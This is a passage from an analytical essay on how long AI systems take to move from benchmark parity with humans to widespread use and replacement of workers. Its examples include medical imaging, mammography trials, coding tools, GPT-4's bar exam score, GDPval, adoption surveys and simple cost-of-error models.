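England's experience suggests that organisation alone is not enough. A 2016 evaluation of 20,258 screening visits found that software could replace the first human grader and save money, yet ten years later the programme had not widely adopted it. Part of the difficulty is choosing a product. When researchers tested eight systems on about 200,000 London screening visits, the systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of the most dangerous cases, compared with 96.4% for the first human graders. But they raised false alarms for between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible disease, and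 would remove between 26% and 77% of visits from the graders' queue. An American test of seven systems on veterans' images found sensitivities from 51% to 86%.

Parity for Google's research system is therefore weak evidence about the product that a health service might buy. The financial incentive may also be weak, since Retinal Physician puts the possible saving in England at £8 million to £10 million a year, which is about £4 for each person screened.

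| Event in diabetic eye screening | Date | Lag from November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland introduces automated triage | 2011 | About −5 years |
| FDA authorises IDx-DR without a doctor's review | April 2018 | +1 year 5 months |
| US billing code takes effect | January 2021 | +4 years 2 months |
| Software reads half of US screening cases | Not by September 2026 | At least +9 years 10 months |

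In the earlier examples, people used a technology widely before anyone trusted it to work alone. With medical images, the FDA allowed AI to work in place of a human within a year and a half, but the technology is still not widely used.

### CheXNet and the advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group had built AlexNet, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". A year later his view seemed to gain support from a Stanford group whose leaders included Pranav Rajpurkar, who had also created the SQuAD reading test. *CheXNet* (2017) described a neural network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, and claimed that the network did better than practising radiologists.

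Four radiologists and CheXNet each judged 420 X-rays and were scored on F1, the combination of precision and recall that SQuAD also uses. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, but the best radiologist scored 0.442. All the scores are low because the answer key was the other readers' opinions, which often differed. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history or earlier scans, which they would normally consult.

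The training labels attracted more criticism. The network learned from over 100,000 X-rays whose labels came from software that searched old radiology reports. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner examined samples in 2017 and argued that many labels did not match the images. That objection matters less for the pneumonia comparison, because the four radiologists had labelled the test images themselves. But the comparison measured agreement between readers, and nobody checked whether the patients had pneumonia.

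Hinton's advice turned out badly for anyone who followed it, because radiology does not appear to have declined. Deena Mousa reports in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 diagnostic radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average income was $520,000, the second highest of any medical specialty and more than 48% above its 2015 level. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over that decade, so the real increase was closer to a tenth.

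The FDA had cleared more than 700 radiology AI products, and one 2024 estimate was that 48% of radiologists used AI at all. That was about seven years after CheXNet, so assistive AI could generously be placed near the threshold for widespread use. But a radiologist counts as a user even if the software analyzes only a few of their scans. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or using radiology AI reported a high degree of success.

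### Mousa's three explanations

Mousa argues that radiology software performs worse in hospitals than in tests, that regulators and insurers are reluctant to let it work alone, and that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

Most products answer one question about one kind of scan, such as whether a chest scan shows a lung nodule. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60% of products are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans that American hospitals perform. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the test data. Of the products in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a system that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

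The rules favour software that assists a doctor over autonomous software. The maker of assistive software only has to show the FDA that it performs as well as a product already on the market, and a physician still reads the scan and signs the report. The maker of autonomous software has to prove, among other things, that it will reject any image it cannot handle. Retraining a product can require new approval, so the versions on sale tend to be behind the best available technology.

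Even an authorised system may leave a hospital without insurance cover if a patient sues. Mousa reports that malpractice policies now often pay only for readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers can reasonably fear a defect that harms many patients at once. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability itself, provided the clinic follows the conditions on the label. Hanhart and colleagues call this exceptional, since most vendors leave responsibility with the physician. The consequences of error affect deployment in other fields too, but in medicine insurers and vendors have written them into contracts.

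Mousa's point about the rest of the job relies on a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36% of their time reading images. A reader of the essay objected that this figure understates the work people have in mind when they talk about replacing radiologists. The remaining time included meals, teaching and interventional radiology, in which doctors carry out procedures guided by images. Not every radiologist teaches or does interventional work. Conversations with colleagues took up less than 18% of the time. The reader thought that reading could easily fill most of the working day for a radiologist who mainly reads scans.

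The objection seems right, and it affects how much time AI could save. If software halved the time spent reading scans, a radiologist who spends 36% of the day reading would save 18% of the day, while one who spends 60% would save 30%. Either saving would be enough to reduce hiring if the number of scans stayed the same.

The number of scans has risen in the past. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, which build up detailed cross-sections of the body. Results also came back faster, and doctors ordered more scans. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs because of the change. This history explains the employment figures better than the 36% figure does, but it does not explain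 why people still read nearly every scan. The problems with performance, regulation and insurance are more relevant to that.

### Computer-aided mammography, 1998 to 2018

Computer-aided detection software, an earlier technology, reached patients without these difficulties. It marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and left the decision to the radiologist. In early trials, radiologists with the software were more accurate than radiologists without it. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare began paying for it in 2001, adding about $7 to the fee for each screening mammogram. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms.

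This software passed the halfway mark for widespread use within 12 years of approval, although no one claimed it matched a radiologist. It fitted into work radiologists were already doing and brought in extra money for each image. By contrast, a primary care clinic that buys an eye-screening system has to start offering a new service.

Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 American clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancers. Several other large studies had similar results. A review compared the software with double reading, in which a second clinician checks every mammogram. The software led to 10% more women being called back and did not increase the number of cancers found, whereas double reading found more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks.

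The early trials had not shown how radiologists would behave once they relied on the software every day. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68%. The difference was greatest for cancers that the software had missed. Many specialists seem to have taken the lack of a mark to mean that the breast was healthy. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018, about 17 years after it began.

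Computer-aided detection shows that widespread use does not prove a technology works. A forecaster who counted only the mammograms read with it would have called it one of the great successes of medical AI.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Modern AI has since done much better in MASAI, a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

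Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, and the trial's control group received this standard care. For the other group, AI estimated the risk that each mammogram showed cancer. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them, so a person still looked at every image.

Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and did not cause more false alarms. Interim results had shown that radiologists had to do 44% fewer readings with AI. The older software, by contrast, had increased biopsies without finding more cancers.

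Those percentages need some care, because the trial calculated them from two kinds of cancer:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screenings, often because a woman has noticed symptoms. Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Some of the extra cancers might have grown too slowly ever to harm the woman. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence that AI catches dangerous tumours earlier. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that AI can safely replace many second readings, but weaker evidence that it will save lives.

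The trial's design suits European programmes better than American ones. Most American clinics have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they would not save as much work because they have no second reading to remove. Like Sweden, Britain uses two readers. Its government announced its own trial in February 2025, after the Swedish interim results, and plans to include nearly 700,000 women to test whether one specialist with AI can do the work of two.

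## Language models, 2021 to 2026: immediate release and uneven use

People can use a chatbot to draft a contract or write a computer program without a regulator's approval or a billing code. Companies have usually released large language models, which learn to predict text and then to follow instructions, within days of publishing their test scores, and sometimes earlier. Use has since spread quickly but remains light. In the second quarter of 2026, about 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs, but it assisted with only about 6% of working hours.

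### Copilot and HumanEval

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, opened a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines of a program as the programmer types, on 29 June 2021. Copilot ran on a version of Codex, an OpenAI language model with extra training on public code from GitHub. Some programmers were already using Copilot when OpenAI published test results for Codex the following month in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).

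The benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks. Each task describes in words what a short program should do, and a model's answer is correct only if it passes a series of tests. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) gives the main measure as pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts passes. With one attempt per task, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the tasks. A model one-fortieth the size solved 13.2%, and further training raised the large model's score to 37.7%.

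If Codex had the same 28.8% chance on every task and every attempt, the share it solved within k attempts would be:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − 0.288)^k

That gives 82% for five attempts and almost 100% for a hundred. With a hundred attempts, Codex actually solved 70.2% of the tasks, so it must have been fairly reliable on some tasks and almost always failed on others.

OpenAI did not report a human baseline. The tasks are short exercises, so a competent programmer would probably solve nearly all of them, and Codex was far from that level. Copilot was still useful, for much the same reason as photo search. A programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it and can reject a bad one in a few seconds. Finishing a partly written line is also easier than writing a whole program from a description. GitHub began charging individual programmers $10 a month in June 2022.

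### Scores published on launch day

The record-setting speech and reading systems of 2016 to 2018 combined several models, and turning them into products took separate engineering work. A company that develops a language model tests more or less the same model that it sells, and that one model can sit a law exam, write software and summarise a report. The company can therefore announce the scores and start selling the model on the same day.

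OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, along with its score on the American bar exam. Subscribers to the paid version of ChatGPT could use the model that day. Microsoft said its Bing chatbot had already been running on an early version for five weeks.

A company may have built a model months before releasing it and its benchmark scores on the same day. GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the next seven months testing and adjusting it. Because the company chooses when to publish both the score and the product, a lag of zero is a poor measure of how long the work took.

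The pattern continued in September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the new model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Selected organisations got access on the day of the announcement, and paying subscribers were to follow within days.

At the same launch, however, OpenAI held back one dangerous skill. Without its usual safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The version on sale refuses to write even a demonstration attack, though OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions over the following weeks.

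### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, combines multiple-choice questions with essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 297, enough to pass in every jurisdiction, according to Tech Brew (2024). OpenAI said in the first paragraph of its announcement that this put the model around the top 10% of test-takers (Boing Boing, *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all*, 2024).

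A percentile depends on who else took the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the top-10% figure to a February sitting in Illinois. People who fail the main exam in July often try again in February, and they tend to score lower than the general population of test-takers. Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, recalculated the percentile for other groups:

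| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | About 90th percentile | Not given |
| July test-takers | About 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The last row is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to consult GPT-4 or a lawyer, because people who failed the exam can't practise. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 was close to average overall but weak on the essays, which resemble a lawyer's work more than multiple-choice questions do. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that those researchers rejected the lower percentile.

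The correction is large, but it hardly changes the date when AI matched humans on the exam. GPT-4 scored above the median first-time candidate and just below the median candidate who passed, so it would have been fair to say in March 2023 that it did about as well as a typical new lawyer on the exam as a whole.

Some lawyers were already using ChatGPT before the exam result. About two weeks before GPT-4 came out, two of them filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. A federal judge in New York fined them for it in June 2023.

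Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) provides more recent evidence on legal work. It describes a national survey, conducted between August 2025 and May 2026, that asked nearly 14,000 American workers which of their occupation's main tasks they did with AI. Workers used AI to research laws and precedents considerably more than standard predictions suggested, but used it less than predicted to check documents for accuracy and compliance. Lawyers do these tasks, but so do compliance staff and others. The difference makes sense because a lawyer can look up a case that AI has found, while an error that AI misses in a final check may go straight to a court or a client.

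### GDPval, a test built from office work

An exam tests only a sample of what a profession knows, so OpenAI built a benchmark from the things professionals produce. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation, and OpenAI made 220 of them public. The products include legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

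For each task, an expert grader compares a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and judges whether one is better or they are equally good. In September 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

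That percentage counts ties in the model's favour. If a model is exactly as good as the experts, and graders call 10% of comparisons a tie, the model wins 45%, loses 45% and scores 55%. Defining parity as passing 50% is therefore slightly generous, and at 47.6% Claude was still losing more often than it won. With only 220 tasks, the margin of error could be as large as seven percentage points.

Presentation may also affect scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 45% and 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, but 14% on plain text. The article suggests that good formatting may have swayed the graders. The plain-text tasks may also have been different or harder.

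Models passed 50% by a clear margin within three months. In December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 and called it the company's first model to perform at or above expert level. The same comparison put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 60% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 54%. Both had gone on sale in November, so customers could buy a model that passed 50% a few weeks before anyone published its score.

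OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported GDPval scores of 84.9% for that model, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, dates GPT-5.5 to 23 April. OpenAI runs the test and sells some of the models, so small differences call for caution, but a rise from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months is too large to explain that way. By September, OpenAI had left GDPval out of the results tables for GPT-6 Astra.

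Artificial Analysis also runs its own version of the benchmark, which ranks models against one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, ten points ahead of the third-placed model. On the usual scale for such ratings, it would win about 51% of its contests with that model. The ranking helps buyers choose between models, but it no longer compares them with people.

Axios reported that models completed the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. That comparison leaves out the time a person spends checking the result. Suppose an expert needs seven hours to do a task and one hour to check a model's version, and redoes it whenever the model's version is worse:

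expected hours = 1 + (share of outputs that are worse × 7)

At the September 2025 score, 52.4% of outputs are worse, and the expert spends 4.7 hours on average. At the April 2026 score, the average falls to 2.1 hours. Using the model saves time even when most of its outputs are worse, and the saving does not jump at 50%. However fast the model is, the saving cannot exceed sevenfold while someone spends an hour checking.

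### The Remote Labor Index

A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), in which AI performed much worse. The study used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including work in game development, architecture, product design and animation. An AI agent received the client's brief and files and had to produce the finished work. Evaluators compared this with the freelancer's version and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%.

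Different models don't explain the gap. GPT-5 took both tests, and scored about 40% on GDPval and under 2% on the Remote Labor Index.

One difference was that the freelancers had spent an average of about 29 hours on each project, compared with about seven for a GDPval task. Longer work offers more chances to go wrong. If an agent gets each part of a job right 90% of the time, and the client needs all twenty parts, only 12% of the jobs will be acceptable. This calculation is too pessimistic, because real agents can sometimes go back and fix a mistake, but it shows how a fairly competent system can fail at most jobs.

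The products also differ. GDPval mostly involves documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models can write directly. An animation or a building design requires specialised software and the ability to judge whether the result looks right. In late 2025 agents still used such software poorly. A video that stops halfway or a 3D model with a missing wall is useless to a client, even if the rest is good.

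The scoring adds to the difference. GDPval gives a model full credit for a report that is marginally better than one professional's, even if both have faults, while the Remote Labor Index requires work that is good enough to deliver. GDPval is therefore closer to the situation of a manager who assigns work and checks it, and the Remote Labor Index to that of a client who wants to replace the freelancer altogether. Neither test includes much of the conversation in which a client and a professional work out what the client wants.

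A score of 2.5% is a poor guide to what agents could do a year later. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, more than twice the 18.1% of the company's previous model. Astra also scored 72.6% on a test of using ordinary computer programs. But both tests differ from the 240 freelance projects in tasks and scoring, so these results don't show how many of those projects Astra would complete.

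### Hundreds of millions of users

In November 2023, a year after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI said that 100 million people used it every week. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records a figure of over 800 million at the company's developer conference in October 2025. CTV News reports that the figure reached 900 million in late February 2026 and that OpenAI later passed a billion active users. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

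ChatGPT thus passed the threshold for widespread use no more than eight months after the bar exam claim. But most of those early users did not have GPT-4, the model that took the exam. The free version ran on an older model until May 2024, when OpenAI began offering a successor to GPT-4 to everyone. A lag of about 14 months is more realistic for GPT-4's level of ability.

Counts of weekly users include people who ask one question a week. To measure how much people use generative AI, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed over 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024. They found that 39.4% had used it and that 28% of workers used it for their jobs, according to NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they concluded that it was spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet had. Narayanan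 and Kapoor cite their estimate that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

The survey now runs every quarter, and the economists have revised the early figures. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts use in the third quarter of 2024 at 44.6% instead of 39.4%. The revised estimate for working hours in 2024 is 4.1%, which is above the top of the original range. Comparing the original estimates with those for 2026 would therefore exaggerate the growth. The current series gives these figures, with the data on work from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*:

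| United States, ages 18 to 64 | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their jobs in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Working hours it assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Working hours it saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Assisted hours grew by about half, mostly because more people were using AI. Dividing assisted hours by weekly users gives a rough measure of reliance per user, which was about 15% of working time in 2024 and 16% in 2026 if users work the same hours as everyone else. Reliance per user barely changed over those two years, even though models improved greatly.

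The time savings are workers' own estimates, which may be too high. If they are accurate, the average worker saves 2.2% of work time, or 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, and someone who uses AI every week saves a little over two hours.

Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* suggests somewhat wider use, reporting Gallup's finding that 52% of American workers used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup asks about AI in general, which may account for some of the gap with the 45% above. Only 30% used it a few times a week or more, and 15% used it daily. The most common purposes were writing, looking things up and working through problems. Only 16% of users used it to help with coding, though coding was one of the uses that people most often said improved their productivity.

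### Occupations and tasks

The averages hide large differences between jobs. According to Equitable Growth's article, in 40% of occupations at least half of workers use AI. These occupations have therefore reached the threshold for widespread use in professional work. Use is highest among computer and information research scientists, at 87.3%, but it is only 10.4% among licensed practical nurses and 5.3% among animal caretakers.

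AI use is much lower when counted by task. The survey showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they regularly did with AI. For fewer than 3% of tasks, more than half of the workers who did the task regularly used AI for it. The highest share was 61.3%, for reading documents for technical information. Even in an occupation where nearly everyone uses AI, one person may use it to write reports and another to analyse data.

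A job's tasks explain only part of the variation in AI use. Researchers have scored occupations by how suitable their tasks seem for AI, and some of these scores account for roughly half of the differences in use between occupations. But only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, compared with a predicted 61%, while 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the prediction. Privacy rules probably limit use among the secretaries. Within an occupation, people who had used AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks than newer users did, so some of the delay seems to come from individuals learning what it is good for.

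### How many businesses use AI

Estimates of the share of businesses using AI range from about a quarter to more than two-thirds. The Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 American firms every two weeks. In late September and early October 2026, 24.6% had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September. That figure apparently comes from customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, who are unlikely to be typical. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

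Firm size accounts for some of this. The Census Bureau counts each business equally, whatever its size, and most businesses are small. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) calculates that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from the end of 2025 and finds that about 18% of firms and about 41% of workers used AI. TechInformed reports that a third survey, of senior managers, suggested that 78% of the labour force worked for a firm that had adopted AI. All three figures could be right, because a large employer counts as an adopter when one department starts using AI, even if most of its staff never do.

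Census figures from before and after November 2025 are also not directly comparable, because the survey question changed. The survey had asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and a shopkeeper who used it only to write emails might reasonably have answered no. The new question asked about any business function. Willison found that about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025 and about 30% in early 2026, so a chart that ignored the new wording would show adoption more than doubling in a few months. In October 2026 the Bureau reworded the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

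Firms that have adopted AI vary widely in how much they use it. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the 10% of its business customers who use AI most generate 8.3 times as much text per active user as typical customers. More than two-thirds of the executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but they averaged an hour and a half a week.

### Lags so far

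The lag can be measured from March 2023, the date of the bar exam claim, or from December 2025, when OpenAI published GDPval scores above 50%.

| Deployment stage | Lag from March 2023 | Lag from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First product with a model that reached the score | −5 weeks | About −3 weeks |
| 100 million weekly ChatGPT users (by November 2023) | At most +8 months | About −2 years |
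| Half of American workers use AI in their jobs (by June 2026, according to Gallup) | At most +3 years 3 months | At most +6 months |
| Half of the people who do a typical task use AI for it (not by May 2026) | At least +3 years 2 months | At least +5 months |
| AI replaces workers on a large scale (not by February 2026) | At least +2 years 11 months | At least +2 months |

The third row depends on which survey is used. Bick and colleagues found that 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. At the previous year's pace, that share would reach 50% in the fourth quarter. For office work in general, GDPval is a better starting point than a law exam, which has little to do with most of that work. But workers had already been using AI for three years when models passed 50% on GDPval, so the short lags in the right-hand column reflect how late the test came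 as much as how quickly people responded.

The last two stages are incomplete. The best evidence on substitution comes from asking firms about jobs. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.6% said AI had reduced employment and 2.8% said AI had increased it. Two years later, the figures were 2.0% and 2.3%, and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were similar for small and large firms, though businesses in the information sector reported more change than others.

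A firm's total employment is an imprecise measure of how much AI replaces human work. A company that replaces freelance illustrators with AI would report no change in its own workforce, and so would one that lets AI do a task unchecked and moves the employee to other work. The second survey also ended in February 2026, before the latest agents came out. Still, if AI had been replacing employees on a large scale by then, more than one firm in fifty would probably have noticed.

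Executives expect AI to have larger effects than they have seen so far. Nine in ten told Yotzov and colleagues that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, executives predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

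## What determines the length of the lag

In the cases so far, the first product came anywhere from about 19 years before the parity claim to 17 months after it. The table lists the main dates and adds driverless taxis, which have no fixed benchmark.

| Task | Parity claim | First product | Widespread use | Substitution | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching one's own photos | February 2015 | May 2013 | October 2015 | Nobody did the task before | None that delayed release |
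| Obeying spoken commands | October 2016 | 2011 (Siri) | No reliable count | Nobody did the task before | Noise and accents |
| Transcribing speech | October 2016 | 2009 (voicemail) | No reliable count | Feasible for clear recordings by early 2022 | Wrong words that readers miss |
| Answering questions from text | January 2018 | Several years earlier (customer service) | By October 2024 (AI Overviews) | No clear date | Telling good sources from bad |
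| Translating | March 2018 | 2006 (Google Translate) | By April 2016 | Partial | Errors that show only across a whole document |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | November 2016 | April 2018 | Not by September 2026 | April 2018, for some patients | Adding a new service to clinics |
| Reading X-rays and other scans | 2017 (pneumonia) | 1998 (older mammography software) | About 48% of radiologists in 2024 | No | Liability, regulation and narrow products |
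| Office and legal work | March 2023 (bar exam) | February 2023 (Bing) | By June 2026, on Gallup's count | Not on a large scale by February 2026 | Checking the results |
| Driving a taxi | No fixed benchmark | 2020 (Waymo) | No | 2020, in limited areas | Proving that serious crashes are rare |

Most of the first products were released while the AI was still worse than people. The delays are mainly in the last two stages, working without a human expert and reaching widespread use, which can come in either order. Google Translate had hundreds of millions of users while customers still paid translators for important work. Eye-screening software and driverless taxis work without a human expert, but few people use them.

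### When AI alone is cheaper

A simple cost comparison accounts for much of this pattern. Suppose a firm pays people to do a task and is considering whether to have AI do it with nobody checking. The change saves money if:

c_AI + F/N + m × L × (e_AI + d) < c_H + L × e_H

The right-hand side is the cost of using people. A person costs c_H per case and makes a mistake in a share e_H of cases, and each mistake costs the firm L on average. On the left, c_AI is the cost of running the AI on one case. F is the cost of setting up the system and N is the number of cases it will handle, so F/N is the set-up cost per case. The AI's error rate is e_AI on the benchmark and e_AI + d in actual use. The multiplier m is 1 if an AI's mistake costs the firm the same as a person's, and higher if it costs more, for example because an insurer refuses to pay.

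With the same benchmark score, an AI can cost a firm more or less than a person, depending on how often it makes mistakes in use and how much they cost. Say a person costs $30 per case, the AI costs $1 per case to run and $5 per case to set up, and a mistake costs $1,000. If both make mistakes in 5% of cases, the total cost per case is $56 for the AI and $80 for the person. If the AI's error rate is five percentage points higher in use than on the benchmark, its cost rises to $106, and the firm should keep the person. The AI also costs $106 if its error rate stays at 5% but each of its mistakes costs the firm $2,000.

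The same numbers give the highest benchmark error rate at which the AI is still cheaper, which depends heavily on the cost of a mistake:

| Loss per mistake | Break-even benchmark error | Break-even with two extra points of error in use |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 29% | 27% |
| $1,000 | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| $10,000 | 5.2% | 3.2% |

In every row, people make mistakes in 5% of cases. When a mistake costs $100, the AI can be wrong almost six times as often as a person and the firm still breaks even, because it saves $24 a case on labour. When a mistake costs $10,000, that saving hardly matters. Because the AI's error rate is two percentage points higher in use than on the benchmark, it then has to beat people on the benchmark by almost two points for the firm to break even. Matching people on the benchmark is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for AI to replace them.

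An AI tool can make far more errors in use than in testing. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis. In testing, the tool could therefore pick up cases that doctors had already recognised, when a warning was no longer useful.

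The cost of a mistake also explains why AI that assists people spreads so much earlier than AI that replaces them. The AI in the earlier example costs $106 per case because it is wrong 10% of the time in use. If a person checks each result for $10 and catches nine in ten mistakes, and the firm has those cases redone by people for $80 each, the average cost falls to about $33 per case, well below the $80 for people alone. Radiology software and machine-translated drafts both fit this pattern. The saving depends on people continuing to check properly, which many specialists in the 2004 mammography experiment did not do.

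The rule treats the loss from a mistake as an average, but a firm may care more about one disaster than about many small losses with the same total. It also assumes that the firm knows its error rate in use before it decides, but finding that out can take years.

### Tasks that nobody did before

For many of the most popular AI products, there was no human worker to replace. The alternative was to leave the task undone, so the relevant comparison is with V, the value of having it done:

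c_AI + F/N + L × (e_AI + d) < V

Suppose a traveller would pay 20 cents to understand a hotel review in a foreign language. A professional translation might cost $10, so nobody orders one. Machine translation costs a tenth of a cent. If one machine translation in five is misleading, and a misleading one wastes 50 cents' worth of the reader's time, the expected loss is 10 cents. The translation is still worth having, even though that error rate would be unacceptable from a professional translator. Whether the machine matches human accuracy doesn't affect this calculation.

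The photo search and voice assistant rows of the table fit this description, as does much of the use of Google Translate. Their lags are negative, as one would expect if developers released a product as soon as it had some value, which is usually long before it matches an expert.

### Proving a low error rate

When mistakes are expensive, a firm or regulator needs evidence that they are rare, and the amount of evidence depends on how rare. Suppose the true error rate is p and each trial is independent. The chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, a tester needs enough error-free trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

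e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below p takes about 3 ÷ p trials without an error. That is about 60 trials for a rate of 5%, 3,000 for one in 1,000, and three million for one in a million. A single error raises the requirement to about 4.7 ÷ p. The trials also have to resemble the cases the system will handle in use, and a major change to the software can make old trials poor evidence about the new version.

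Tasks with many steps require low error rates even when the stakes are modest, as with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time (0.95^20). To complete the task 95% of the time, it can fail on only about 0.26% of steps, and showing that its error rate is that low would take about 1,170 error-free steps.

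AI agents show a similar loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems then available succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, 99% success would require tasks of less than two minutes. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, but a customer who needs 99% reliability will still have to wait longer than one who accepts 50%.

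### Driverless cars

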